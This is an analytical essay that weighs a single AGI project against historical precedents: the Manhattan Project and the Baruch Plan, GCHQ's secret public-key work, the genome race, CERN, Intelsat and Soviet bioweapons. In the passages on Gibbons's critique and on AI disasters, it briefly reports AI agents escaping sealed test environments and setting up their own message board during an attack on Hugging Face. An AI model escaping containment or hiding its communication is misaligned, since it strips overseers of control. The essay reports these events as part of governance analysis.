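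The project stays ahead for the whole year only if r is less than g/12. With a four-month gap, open progress would have to fall below a third of its usual speed. Shorter pauses are much easier, and the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November is well under four months.

If open developers overtook the project, it could still publish what it had learned about safety that year, and careful developers might use it. But by then anyone could download a model more capable than the one that had worried the project enough to stop, and could remove any safeguards its developer had added.

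A year-long pause works only if open development also stops or slows sharply. An American law could stop American developers from releasing new models, but not Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot. The project would need an agreement with China, or China would have to restrict these models for its own reasons. China's proposed export limits make that somewhat more likely than it was a year ago. But even if Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, they could keep building closed ones.

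The measured gaps might also be the wrong ones for this purpose, because they compare only public releases. A project that kept its best models secret could be further ahead than outsiders knew.

### Would a single project widen the gap?

Open developers owe some of their progress to closed ones. They can collect a closed model's answers and train their own model on them, a technique loosely called distillation. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude this way. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of one DeepSeek model's reasoning ability to smaller models. If a project had no outside customers, open developers would have no answers to collect from its models.

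Epoch AI guesses that distillation is worth a severalfold increase in a developer's compute, but less than a tenfold one. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so by that estimate distillation narrows the gap without closing it. As a rough illustration, if the leader's effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth as much is a year behind. If distillation triples that developer's effective compute, it is only about six months behind. Taking distillation away would double the gap, so the project could pause for twice as long.

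Secrecy would also slow the spread of ideas. Ideas now spread when researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and outsiders can often work out how a breakthrough was made. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A closed project could keep reading everyone else's research without publishing its own.

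Open release also depends on who can get enough chips to train frontier models. Belfield thinks that by 2030 a frontier training run could cost more than any academic group, start-up or open-source group could raise. Open frontier models would then have to come from a very rich company or a government willing to give them away. In November the United States restricted remote access to advanced American chips because Chinese companies had been using them in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). A merged American project that bought most of the newest chips would leave even fewer for others. If AI also came to do much of the research, the developer with the most chips could extend its lead even faster.

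Kimi K3 is the best evidence against a much wider gap. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert argues that distillation explains at most a small part of the model's success, and that Moonshot mostly did well at ordinary work on data, algorithms and training. If he is right, cutting open developers off from closed models would slow them only a little. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich, whereas nobody used DeepSeek's earlier, widely publicized R1 model for economically valuable work.

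Those customers are another problem for a secret project. If it absorbed the American companies and stopped selling their models, banks, programmers and hospitals would have to get AI from someone else, and most of the best remaining models would be Chinese. Moonshot and Z.ai could spend the extra revenue on chips and researchers. The project could keep its customers by selling access to its models, but then its competitors could train on the answers. In October, Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to copy Claude this way and introduced new restrictions, such as preventing users from editing past conversations to extract the model's reasoning. If restrictions like these work, a project could sell its models without helping its competitors much, though it would have to keep improving the restrictions as people found ways around them.

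## What do nuclear programmes show?

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, usually told people that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build one. His project had an exclusive mission, government ownership, vetted staff and great secrecy, so it is the obvious source of evidence about a single AGI project.

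### A government project run by contractors

By the start of the war, scientists in several countries knew that an atomic bomb was possible in theory. The US Army took over the American work in 1942 and put Groves in charge that September. Britain had started first, but it paused its own programme and joined the American one as a junior partner, sending its experts to work on it.

The government owned the project, but companies and universities did most of the work. DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that made plutonium. People had accused the company of profiteering in the First World War, so it asked only for its costs and a one-dollar fee. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, that separated the kind of uranium used in bombs. The University of California managed Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the physicist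 J. Robert Oppenheimer led the design of the bombs.

At its peak in 1944, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, most of them building or running its plants. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) uses an estimate of $1.9 billion for the total cost, or about $48 billion in 2011 money. Los Alamos accounted for about 4% of that cost.

Chessen and Martell put the project's yearly cost at about 0.4% of American GDP, which they say would be $100 billion today. Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about that much a year once suppliers deliver the compute. In the 1940s only a government would pay for atomic bombs, because no one else wanted to buy them. Private investors and customers already pay for frontier AI, so the Manhattan Project is weak evidence that AGI needs government funding.

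The Manhattan Project is better evidence that a government project can be quick. It tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years after Groves took command. It also tried three ways of separating uranium at once, and made plutonium in case they all failed. Forethought worries that a single AGI project would be less inventive than several companies, but one project can pursue several methods if it has enough money.

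### Secrecy inside the project

Groves wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know they were helping to make a bomb until they heard about Hiroshima. Oppenheimer thought that scientists could not solve hard problems this way, so he held a weekly meeting at Los Alamos where they could discuss one another's work. Groves disliked the meetings but accepted them. Los Alamos was remote and fenced, and censors read the mail.

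The physicist Richard Feynman later described how secrecy nearly caused an accident at Oak Ridge. A visiting scientist from Los Alamos saw workers storing uranium dissolved in water in large containers. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but nobody had told them that a much smaller amount could start a chain reaction in water. The radiation could have killed people nearby, though there would have been no atomic explosion. Los Alamos had to send Feynman to explain the physics that secrecy rules had kept from the people at Oak Ridge.

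Openness did not make Los Alamos safe either. Two of its physicists, both cleared experts who understood the danger, died after separate accidents in 1945 and 1946. Each had set off a brief chain reaction in the same piece of plutonium.

### What the spies took

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team. He had been a Communist in Germany, but British security officers had cleared him, and the Americans relied on their judgement. In 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 19 when he offered to help the Soviets, passed on some of the same information. Neither knew the other was a spy, so Soviet officials could check their reports against each other.

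Both men acted mainly out of political conviction, so a search for debts would not have caught them. Officials might have caught Fuchs if they had taken his past more seriously.

Many of the people who were supposed to oversee the project knew almost nothing about it. When Harry Truman was a senator investigating war spending, he asked about the plants, and the war secretary, Henry Stimson, asked him to leave them alone. Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after Roosevelt's death made him president. Stimson and his colleagues did tell a handful of congressional leaders about the project, and those leaders helped them hide the money in the war budget.

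Secrecy seems to have kept Germany and Japan from learning much about the bomb. But Stalin knew about it long before Truman did, and voters and most of their representatives had no chance to discuss it before the army used it.

### How much did spying help?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying had saved it one to two years. Some historians think it saved less time. Soviet officials feared that the information might be a trick, so they had their own scientists check much of it. The country also had very little uranium at first, a shortage that stolen designs could not fix.

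Soviet scientists learned from public information too. Days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical history of the project. Groves supported its release to justify the project's cost and show scientists which facts they could discuss. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. The first edition mentioned an unexpected poisoning problem in the Hanford reactors. Groves cut the passage from the next edition, but Soviet officials compared the two and noticed the cut.

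The stolen bomb design was useful, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors and factories. Someone who stole an AI training method would likewise still need the chips to use it. Stealing a model's weights would be more like stealing the finished bomb, so it could save a rival far more work than Fuchs and Hall saved the Soviet Union.

### Why Groves expected twenty years

Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry needed to build a bomb and that he could keep it from getting good uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that a trust set up by the United States and its allies controlled 97% of the world's uranium output. But Soviet forces had found uranium in Germany, and Soviet prospectors later found more elsewhere. The shortage probably delayed the Soviet bomb, though by much less than Groves expected. Belfield's plan to control the frontier by buying up the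 newest chips could have the same weakness if a rival learned to make its own.

Other experts had made much better forecasts. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who advised the government on science, wrote in September 1944 that another country could catch up within four years. But secrecy rules stopped people who disagreed with Groves from arguing openly, and others assumed he knew best because he knew the most secrets. His main reason for confidence was his effort to buy up uranium, which he also kept secret, so few people could question it.

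A simple calculation might have made officials more cautious. Zaidi and Dafoe credit Carl Shulman with pointing out that Soviet GDP in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. A Soviet project that cost the same and took four years would have used less than 2% of GDP a year (1/14 divided by 4).

Secrecy also confused American military planners. In January 1946 they drew up a plan that required 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the country had about seven.

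Hastings-Woodhouse fears that the builders of AGI might exaggerate a rival's progress. Groves underestimated his rival's progress, which is a dangerous mistake for a project that plans to use its lead to pause. If its leaders believe they are three years ahead when they are only one year ahead, they might plan a pause that is longer than their lead.

### The government monopoly

In 1946 Congress moved control of atomic energy from the army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Atomic Energy Act gave the Commission ownership of nearly all the material that could fuel a bomb and the plants that produced that material. Companies could work as contractors but could not own a reactor. The law treated information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment someone discovered it, even if that person did not work for the government.

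The Act also ended most cooperation with Britain. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed during the war to work together, but most members of Congress did not know this when they voted. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. Countries that joined an American-led AGI project, such as Belfield's or MacAskill's, would also risk being cut off if they handed over their researchers and chips before they had a binding public treaty.

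The government's monopoly on reactors lasted eight years, until Congress let companies own and run them under licence in 1954. The government still owned the fuel for another decade. The Commission now had to both promote and regulate the nuclear industry. Critics complained that promotion came first, and in 1974 Congress gave the two jobs to different agencies. An AGI project that approved its own models would have much the same conflict of interest.

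### The Oppenheimer hearing

After the war Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Commission. In October 1949 they recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon than the atomic bomb, but Truman ordered one. The Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953, and a three-person board held a hearing on it the following spring.

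Some of the security concerns had a factual basis. Oppenheimer had been close to many Communists in the 1930s, and in 1943 he lied to security officers about a friend who had sounded him out about passing information to the Soviet Union. But Groves cleared him in 1943 despite his Communist ties, and the Commission cleared him again in 1947, when it also knew about the lie. By 1954 he had made powerful enemies by opposing the hydrogen bomb.

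The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbed the majority. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result by four votes to one. It cited defects in his character and did not rely on his views about the bomb. The FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers and passed on what it heard, and the lawyers could not see some of the secret evidence. In 2022 the Energy Department cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

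Oppenheimer's case shows how officials can silence a critic by revoking his clearance, without openly punishing the criticism. Someone who loses access to secrets can no longer read the evidence in the dispute, so their arguments soon become out of date. A formal channel for dissent would do little to protect an AI safety researcher who could lose their clearance over an old friendship. Oppenheimer could continue to run a research institute in Princeton, but if a single project were the only legal place to work on frontier models, a researcher who lost their clearance would have to leave the field.

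### A plan for one international owner

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, proposed giving control of atomic energy to an international body. Oppenheimer wrote much of the plan, which is the closest historical precedent for MAGIC, the proposed world laboratory.

The new body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and dangerous nuclear plants. It would also do its own research, including on weapons, because inspectors who were not at the forefront of the science might not recognise a new threat. Countries could still run power stations, under licence and with fuel from the Authority.

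The committee thought that inspections alone would fail, because a mine or refinery looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs. If the Authority were the only legal owner of mines and refineries, inspectors would not have to guess at anyone's intentions. The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that if the agreement broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have all of them.

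The plan had a technical flaw. Oppenheimer believed the Authority could "denature" fuel by mixing in material that would make it useless for bombs but still usable in power stations. This does not work in practice. An AI treaty would have the same problem if it let everyone run models with supposedly permanent safeguards and people learned to remove them.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch altered it in ways that favoured the United States and private business. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", meaning the living and the dead (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a very different plan.

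| Question | Acheson and Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the dangerous plants? | The Authority | The Authority | Each country |
| Who owns the mines and refineries? | The Authority | Private companies could, under supervision | Each country |
| When does the United States give up its bombs? | In stages | In stages, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months |
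| What happens to a country that cheats? | Others get a warning and can respond | Swift punishment, possibly an atomic attack | It punishes offenders under its own laws |
| Can a great power veto action? | The plan did not change the veto | No | Yes |

Baruch cared most about ending the veto, which let any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council block its decisions. Critics pointed out that the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the agreement and began to build bombs, the others would have to threaten war to stop it, whether or not it had a veto.

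The order of the steps mattered more. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal how much uranium it had and how far its atomic research had got while the United States still had its bombs and had revealed little. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared this to asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

Negotiators voted on Baruch's plan in December 1946. Ten countries supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The United States made and tested bombs throughout the talks.

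### Could a better plan have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks would probably have failed even with better policymaking, because there were too many obstacles. Historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of international control, since he wanted his own bomb and thought he could catch up. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years and gave the plan only weak support. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring also turned much of the public against sharing anything.

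Nuclear inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have let foreigners travel widely in the Soviet Union and learn its military secrets. The weaker checks that Stalin could accept would probably have missed a hidden bomb programme. An AI agreement might face the same problem if inspectors had to look closely at a rival's data centres.

This was only one attempt, and Zaidi and Dafoe had far fewer historical studies of Soviet decisions to draw on than of American ones. Still, supporters of MAGIC can take some encouragement from the early history. A plan that would have sounded absurd in 1940 was official American policy by 1946, because people had just lived through a world war and seen the bomb destroy two cities. AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster. Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, which summarises an analysis from *Foreign Affairs*, argues that recent escapes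 of AI models from test environments are unlikely to create lasting political pressure by themselves, because they have not done large-scale damage.

### How AI differs from the bomb

An atomic bomb contains rare material that takes huge plants to produce, and each bomb works only once. Copying an AI model costs almost nothing by comparison. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but controlling chips cannot recover a stolen model.

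The Manhattan Project also had a clear goal. Physicists already understood the basic science of fission, and the test in July 1945 showed that the bomb worked. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, and researchers may disagree about whether a system counts as AGI even after they have built it, so it could be hard to tell when an AGI project had finished.

Rivals in AI may also have no natural point at which to stop competing. Even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Once a country has enough bombs to strike back after any attack, more bombs add little to its power, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which better AI would stop adding to it.

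The most important difference for a single project is that it would start after private companies had already built an industry. Groves had no atomic industry to take over, but an AGI project would have to absorb or close companies that already have the staff, the inventions and many millions of customers. The historian Adam Tooze argues in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) that AI is new among geopolitical threats because it came from private companies, specifically from the search engine and advertising business. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, concludes that it is too late for governments to monopolise AI development.

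Poneman may be too pessimistic about what a determined government could do, since the United States has taken control of private industries in wartime. But a takeover would be a very different task from the one Groves had. A government might also be able to protect military secrets without one. Governments buy aircraft, computers and explosives from private industry and keep only certain designs secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of their production a government controls.

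### Gibbons's critique

In a September 2026 article in War on the Rocks, Rebecca Gibbons accepts part of the comparison because she thinks it rightly draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous power. But a president has to win an election, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order to launch a nuclear attack. The head of an AI company answers to investors and faces few similar checks.

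Gibbons also compares how the two technologies are safeguarded. The US military uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. AI companies, by contrast, make money by spreading their products quickly and widely. Gibbons thinks that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts say, they need the same level of protection as nuclear weapons, but she doubts that this is possible. AI agents can also try to escape containment, which nuclear weapons cannot do. During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents set up their own message board and found a way out of a test environment that was meant to be sealed.

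This critique supports much stricter control, but it does not show that one project should have that control. Gibbons wants regulation that covers every developer, tighter test environments, and limits on AI that improves itself, and a government could impose all three on five companies.

### The best defence of the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that use nuclear history to think about AI. In response to critics, who often complain that the two technologies are too different, Hatz argues that many of these studies do not depend on a close similarity. Some borrow ideas such as deterrence to describe how rivals behave. Some show that ambitious proposals can get a serious hearing. Others usefully find that a nuclear policy would fail for AI because of the differences.

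This is a good defence of studying nuclear history but a much weaker one of copying the Manhattan Project, because a model for a new organisation has to suit the job. The argument that the United States should build AGI this way because it built the bomb this way works only if AGI resembles the bomb in the respects that made the project succeed. Those included a known scientific basis, a clear test of success and no existing industry to replace.

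### What carries over

Lessons that depend on people and institutions are more likely to apply to AI than those that depend on uranium. Leaders of a secret AGI project could also overestimate their lead, and officials could still revoke a critic's clearance. Even the secrecy at Los Alamos did not stop important ideas from leaking. In a 2022 study that Hatz reviews, Toby Ord therefore rejects plans to leave most safety research until just before someone builds very powerful AI, because he expects rivals to be close behind, which would leave little time for it.

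Another problem is that any large project could continue after the original reason for it has gone. Gibbons recalls that Albert Einstein came to regret signing the 1939 letter that warned Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. Fear of that bomb persuaded many scientists to join the Manhattan Project. By late 1944, American investigators in Europe had found strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one. The project continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos for that reason. By then the US government had spent most of the money, and it was still at war with Japan.

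An AGI project founded to beat China might be just as hard to stop if China turned out to be far behind. Officials could reduce this risk by specifying in law, before the work begins, what evidence would require a pause and who outside the project would judge that evidence.

The timing of an international offer probably matters too. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, argue that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The superpowers agreed in 1968 on a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but by then each could destroy the other. If China reasoned the same way, the United States would find it hard to persuade China to accept shared control on American terms after building a large lead in AI.

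## What do other secret, public and international programmes show?

The Manhattan Project was secret, was government-owned and had no American competitors, so it is hard to tell which feature led to which results. Five other programmes combined these features differently: a British discovery in cryptography, the project to read the human genome, CERN, the satellite organisation Intelsat, and the Soviet biological weapons programme.

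### A secret discovery in cryptography

Two people used to need a shared secret key before they could exchange coded messages. By the 1960s the British armed forces used so many keys that they were hard to manage, as James Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. Ellis worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and like everyone else he assumed that secret messages required a shared key. Then he came across a wartime report from the Bell telephone company describing a call in which the listener added noise to the line and subtracted it afterwards. An eavesdropper could not make out the speech, even though the callers had never shared a secret.

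In January 1970 Ellis proved in an internal report that written messages could in principle work this way too. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, later found a way for two people to create a shared key in public. Williamson's method is simple enough to show with small numbers:

1. Anna and Ben openly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. They will raise numbers to powers, divide the results by 17 and keep only the remainders.
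2. Anna secretly chooses 6. She works out 3⁶, which is 729, and sends Ben the remainder, 15.
3. Ben secretly chooses 7. He works out 3⁷, which is 2,187, and sends Anna the remainder, 11.
4. Anna raises 11 to the power 6, and Ben raises 15 to the power 7. Both get a remainder of 8, which becomes their key.

An eavesdropper sees 3, 17, 15 and 11 but not 6, 7 or 8. Working backwards is easy with numbers this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on ordinary computers when the numbers have hundreds of digits.

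GCHQ kept its work secret. In 1976 two American academics, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, independently published the general idea and then Williamson's method. In April 1977 three researchers at MIT described a more general version of Cocks's method, now called RSA. GCHQ had therefore been about six years ahead with the idea and a little over three with Cocks's method. Williamson wrote up his method only in August 1976, long after he thought of it and three months before Diffie and Hellman published it.

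GCHQ disclosed its work in 1997. By then the academics had created a new field, and their ideas now underlie most security protocols in regular use on the internet, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the British had made the discovery independently.

The academics also found uses that the British had missed. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that people trying to secure an army did not think about the problems of businesses and ordinary people. He says the British didn't think of digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message, and Ellis's history doesn't mention them. The MIT researchers included signatures in the title of their paper. Schneier also says the British never saw their discovery as a solution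 to the problem of managing keys, but that is hard to believe, because Ellis says the work began with that problem.

A secret AGI project might likewise keep a training method to itself for only a few years, even if nobody stole it. It might keep the method secret for longer than GCHQ did, because mathematicians can test an idea in cryptography with little equipment, while some AI ideas can only be tested in experiments that need thousands of chips. But far more people work on AI today than worked on cryptography outside governments in the 1970s, so outsiders might find the method sooner. The project would probably also miss some civilian uses of its own discoveries.

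### The race to read the human genome

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded effort to read the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. It began in 1990 and aimed to finish by 2005. From 1996 its laboratories had to post new data online within 24 hours, so that anyone could use it.

In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome within three years. The public project then brought its deadline forward to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft before the nearly perfect sequence it had been aiming for. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped at its draft, and the public project finished its sequence in April 2003.

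Celera could restrict how people used its sequence of a gene until the public project had sequenced the same gene. Academics could look at the data for free and use it in non-commercial research. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Celera's customers knew that all the data would be free within about two years, but Venter said they "didn't want to wait for it".

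In *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, Heidi Williams (2012) measured how these restrictions affected later research. The restrictions covered 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total. Among genes first sequenced in 2001, Celera's had an average of 1.2 scientific publications by 2009, and the others had 2.1. Companies and hospitals had developed diagnostic tests using 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

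That comparison could be unfair to Celera, because the public project had targeted some medically important genes, such as the one for Huntington's disease, and may have left Celera with less interesting ones. To address this, Williams followed individual genes over time and found that research on them increased once the restrictions ended. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. The two groups had attracted similar amounts of research before 2001, so the main difference was one extra year of restrictions.

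The genes freed from Celera's restrictions in 2003 soon attracted as many new publications a year as other genes. But for years, scientists knew less about which traits and diseases they affected. Williams could not rule out that one year of restrictions had permanently set research back by a full year. She estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%.

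Williams thinks these mild, temporary restrictions did so much damage because licences were hard to negotiate. A company that had already spent money developing a test was in a weak position when it asked Celera for a licence, and one that asked earlier risked giving its idea away. Other kinds of ownership may do less harm. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that gene patents had no important effect on later research on average.

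Williams's estimate also leaves out the main argument in Celera's favour, that competition sped up the public project. Many observers at the time thought it had. If they were right, Celera may have brought forward research on all the genes while holding back research on 6% of them, and the public could have gained overall.

The genome race gives some support to both competition and public ownership. Competition from a company sped up the public project, which in turn kept the company's advantage brief. A public AI laboratory that published its models might limit a company's power in the same way, but it would have to keep up. The public genome project could finish because the genome was a fixed target. Frontier AI keeps advancing, so a laboratory that was two years behind could stay that far behind indefinitely.

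The 20–30% figure also measures only how much research was lost. Losing gene research is simply a loss, but when a project restricts access to a model that could help people make weapons, some of the lost research is work the restrictions were meant to prevent.

### CERN

After the Second World War, European physicists wanted new ways to get large equipment, and politicians wanted something useful their countries could do together, as Kowarski recounts in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*. CERN satisfied both groups. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN may not do military work and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Its staff may not take instructions from any government.

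Each member state of CERN has one vote, but richer countries pay more. The 25 members' contributions for 2026 were set at 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Germany, Britain and France pay 48% of that and have 12% of the votes. The United States is very unlikely to accept such terms for AGI. CERN's big members have less reason to mind them, because losing a vote about a particle accelerator doesn't threaten anyone's security.

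CERN has shared its benefits unusually widely. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there, and in 1993 CERN made the software free for everyone. CERN has also lasted. The American government cancelled its own giant accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993 after spending about $2 billion, while CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider the following year and built it. A project that several governments have promised to fund may be harder to abandon than one that depends on a single legislature.

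It isn't fast, though. Scientists began thinking about the collider in the early 1980s, and it started up in September 2008, according to CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider*. Within days a badly soldered connection overheated and stopped the machine, which had cost about $10 billion (Swissinfo, *Large Hadron Collider blows out ten candles*). Repairs took over a year. An AI laboratory could probably build faster because, as Chatham House notes, data centres are modular and can grow by adding chips. But if its members took even three years to agree on a budget, the companies would have moved several generations ahead.

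Chatham House, a London think tank, mainly considers a CERN-style laboratory that would study AI safety rather than build the most capable models. The laboratory would depend on companies for access to their systems, and the companies would want to keep many details private. It might also draw safety researchers away from the organisations building the riskiest models.

Openness is the deeper difficulty. CERN can promise to publish everything because, as Belfield points out, particle physics has few military uses. Even so, its convention lets members withhold information when sharing it would harm their security. A laboratory could not both develop frontier AI and promise to publish everything. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes a laboratory that would be open only "where responsible".

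### Intelsat

Intelsat is a better precedent for sharing a technology that makes money and matters to governments. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its early history. In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. But it was losing the space race and wanted a success that would impress poorer countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a system first and serve mainly the rich countries, where most calls were.

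In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite communications system with other countries. Negotiations with the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia produced an interim agreement in August 1964. Intelsat would own the satellites, COMSAT would manage them, and other companies would compete to build them. Members put in capital and paid to use the system. In return they got a share of the income and free access to the technology.

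Votes depended on how much international telephone traffic each country had, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members could take no more than 17% between them, with every founder giving up votes in proportion, and Forethought says this kept the American share above 50.5%. (Its figures don't quite fit together, because 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%. The starting share was probably nearer 61%.)

The United States still could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

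The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the system reached every continent in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy announced the plan. International control evidently does not have to be slow when one member leads, the group is small and the technology mostly works already.

The Europeans accepted the 1964 terms because they could not yet build a rival system and the Americans promised to renegotiate. The permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, ended COMSAT's management of the system by 1979 and made it easier for countries to set up regional systems. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade, then lost business to regional satellites in the 1980s and to fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its member states privatised it in 2001.

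Forethought's draft treaty for AGI copies this two-stage arrangement, postponing the permanent terms until 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes first. This may be the part of the history that applies least well to AGI. The Europeans could wait because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, but a country that controlled AGI for five years might get so far ahead that nobody could make it give anything up. Forethought admits that the United States might be less willing to trade away later influence if it expected its lead to grow. Allies should worry about a growing lead at least as much, and would be wiser to insist on settling the permanent terms at the start.

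Military and commercial uses were also easier to separate for satellites than they would be for AGI. Armed forces built their own satellites for secret messages and left the commercial system to Intelsat, whereas members of an AGI project would share a technology with both military and commercial uses.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop or keep biological weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme to make them. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines, and did make some. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet scientists believed it was cheating too. The treaty did not provide for inspections,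 so they had no good way to check.

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. He heard this from colleagues, so the details may be wrong.

Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. Antibiotics can prevent anthrax if people take them soon enough, so an immediate, honest warning would probably have saved lives. American intelligence suspected an accident at the plant within a year, but some western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible. After President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible, Meselson led a team that found that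 most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the day of the release. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden from the KGB showed that the victims had breathed in the spores.

The Soviet Union kept Biopreparat, its large and illegal biological weapons programme, mostly hidden for about 15 years. Outsiders learned its scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. They could see the factories but not their purpose, which is a problem for any treaty that bans frontier training without letting inspectors check what the chips are used for.

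Supporters of an American project could fairly reply that the Soviet Union had no free press, opposition or independent courts. The United States has hidden accidents too, but less successfully. When thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah in March 1968, the army at first denied responsibility. Within days a senator's office released a document showing that the army had tested nerve gas there just before the deaths began. The secrecy failed because a politician outside the programme could get and publish the document. A secret AGI project would need outsiders with at least that much access.

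### The programmes compared

The table treats Celera separately from the Human Genome Project because they made opposite choices about access.

| Programme | Speed | Leaks | Accidents | Who benefited | How long exclusivity lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cryptography | Under four years from idea to method | None known before academics found it | None known | The government, until academics published | Three to six years for the main ideas |
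| Human Genome Project | 13 years, two ahead of plan | Published its data | No major ones | Everyone, within a day | None |
| Celera | About two years to a draft | Sold its data | No major ones | Paying customers, and academics on conditions | Up to two years, for 6% of genes |
| CERN's collider | 14 years from approval to start | Publishes its results | One breakdown, over a year of repairs | Everyone | None |
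| Intelsat | Five years from founding to global coverage | Shared its technology with members | None that mattered here | Members, by use and investment | Over a decade |
| Soviet biological weapons | No fair measure | Defector revealed its scale after about 15 years | At least 66 deaths at Sverdlovsk | Nobody outside the state | None, though its main rival had stopped |

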